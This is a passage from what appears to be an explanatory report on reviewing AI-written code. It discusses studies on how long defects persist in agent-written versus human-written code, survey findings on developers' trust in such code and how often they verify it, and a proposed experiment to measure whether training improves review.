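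Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the code. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This would fit with developers removing most problems early or not at all, although the older and newer code may differ in other ways. In one project, a function used an undefined variable, so it would crash whenever it ran. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

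We can learn little about silent defects from these figures. The checkers don't test whether code does what it is supposed to do, so they wouldn't flag the shipping function. A team could also catch the problems they do flag by running the same checkers, without training anyone. Liu and colleagues didn't establish whether a person had reviewed each commit, and a problem can disappear because someone rewrote or deleted the code without noticing anything wrong.

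Their study also has no human-written code for comparison. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code written by agents and people in the same 215 projects. Developers didn't modify the agents' lines any sooner than the human-written ones. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code and 32.5% of those that modified human code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) used a cruder measure, whether the last commit to a file before a bug fix came from an AI tool. This happened less often than chance would predict.

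The agent-written code that projects accept doesn't seem to need fixing much more often than human-written code. That is mildly reassuring about the combined result of agents, tests and reviewers, but it doesn't show how many faults the reviewers caught. These records also don't include defects that no one has discovered.

### Self-report, experiments and training

Surveys and experiments both indicate that developers often miss subtle mistakes, rely heavily on tests, and can take longer to review AI-written code. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 38% said reviewing AI-written code took more effort than reviewing colleagues' code. Participants in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment looked longer at code labeled as AI-written.

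Developers may distrust AI-written code in general but feel sure about the function on the screen. This could explain why 96% of developers in Sonar's survey didn't fully trust AI-written code, while participants in the experiments were often confident about code that was wrong. Distrust also doesn't always lead to checking, since only 48% of Sonar's respondents said they always verified AI-written code before committing it. Similarly, the students who said they distrusted such code still submitted insecure encryption.

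The findings on experience conflict more clearly. Experienced developers in the Bangladeshi survey said they read much more carefully, but in Basili and Selby's experiment, years of work hardly predicted how many faults people found. Experienced developers may read more carefully without finding many more faults, or they may overstate how carefully they read. Employers who want to know who reviews well should therefore test people on code with known faults instead of asking about their habits.

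None of these sources isolates the effect of training. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* recommends that employers teach new developers how to verify AI-written code, but its researchers didn't train anyone. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which draws on project histories, suggests that the bugs it traced to merged changes may have declined because reviewers became more familiar with AI-written code or because the models improved. Better requests could also explain the decline.

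A large company could separate these explanations by giving a course to randomly chosen teams and comparing how many defects later reached users from their code and from other teams' code. All the teams would use the same models, so an improvement in the models wouldn't favour either group. To tell whether the course improved developers' detection of mistakes or their requests to the models, the company would also have to give both groups the same set of correct and faulty changes to review. Few companies are ready to do this, since only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisation tracked defects that reach production.
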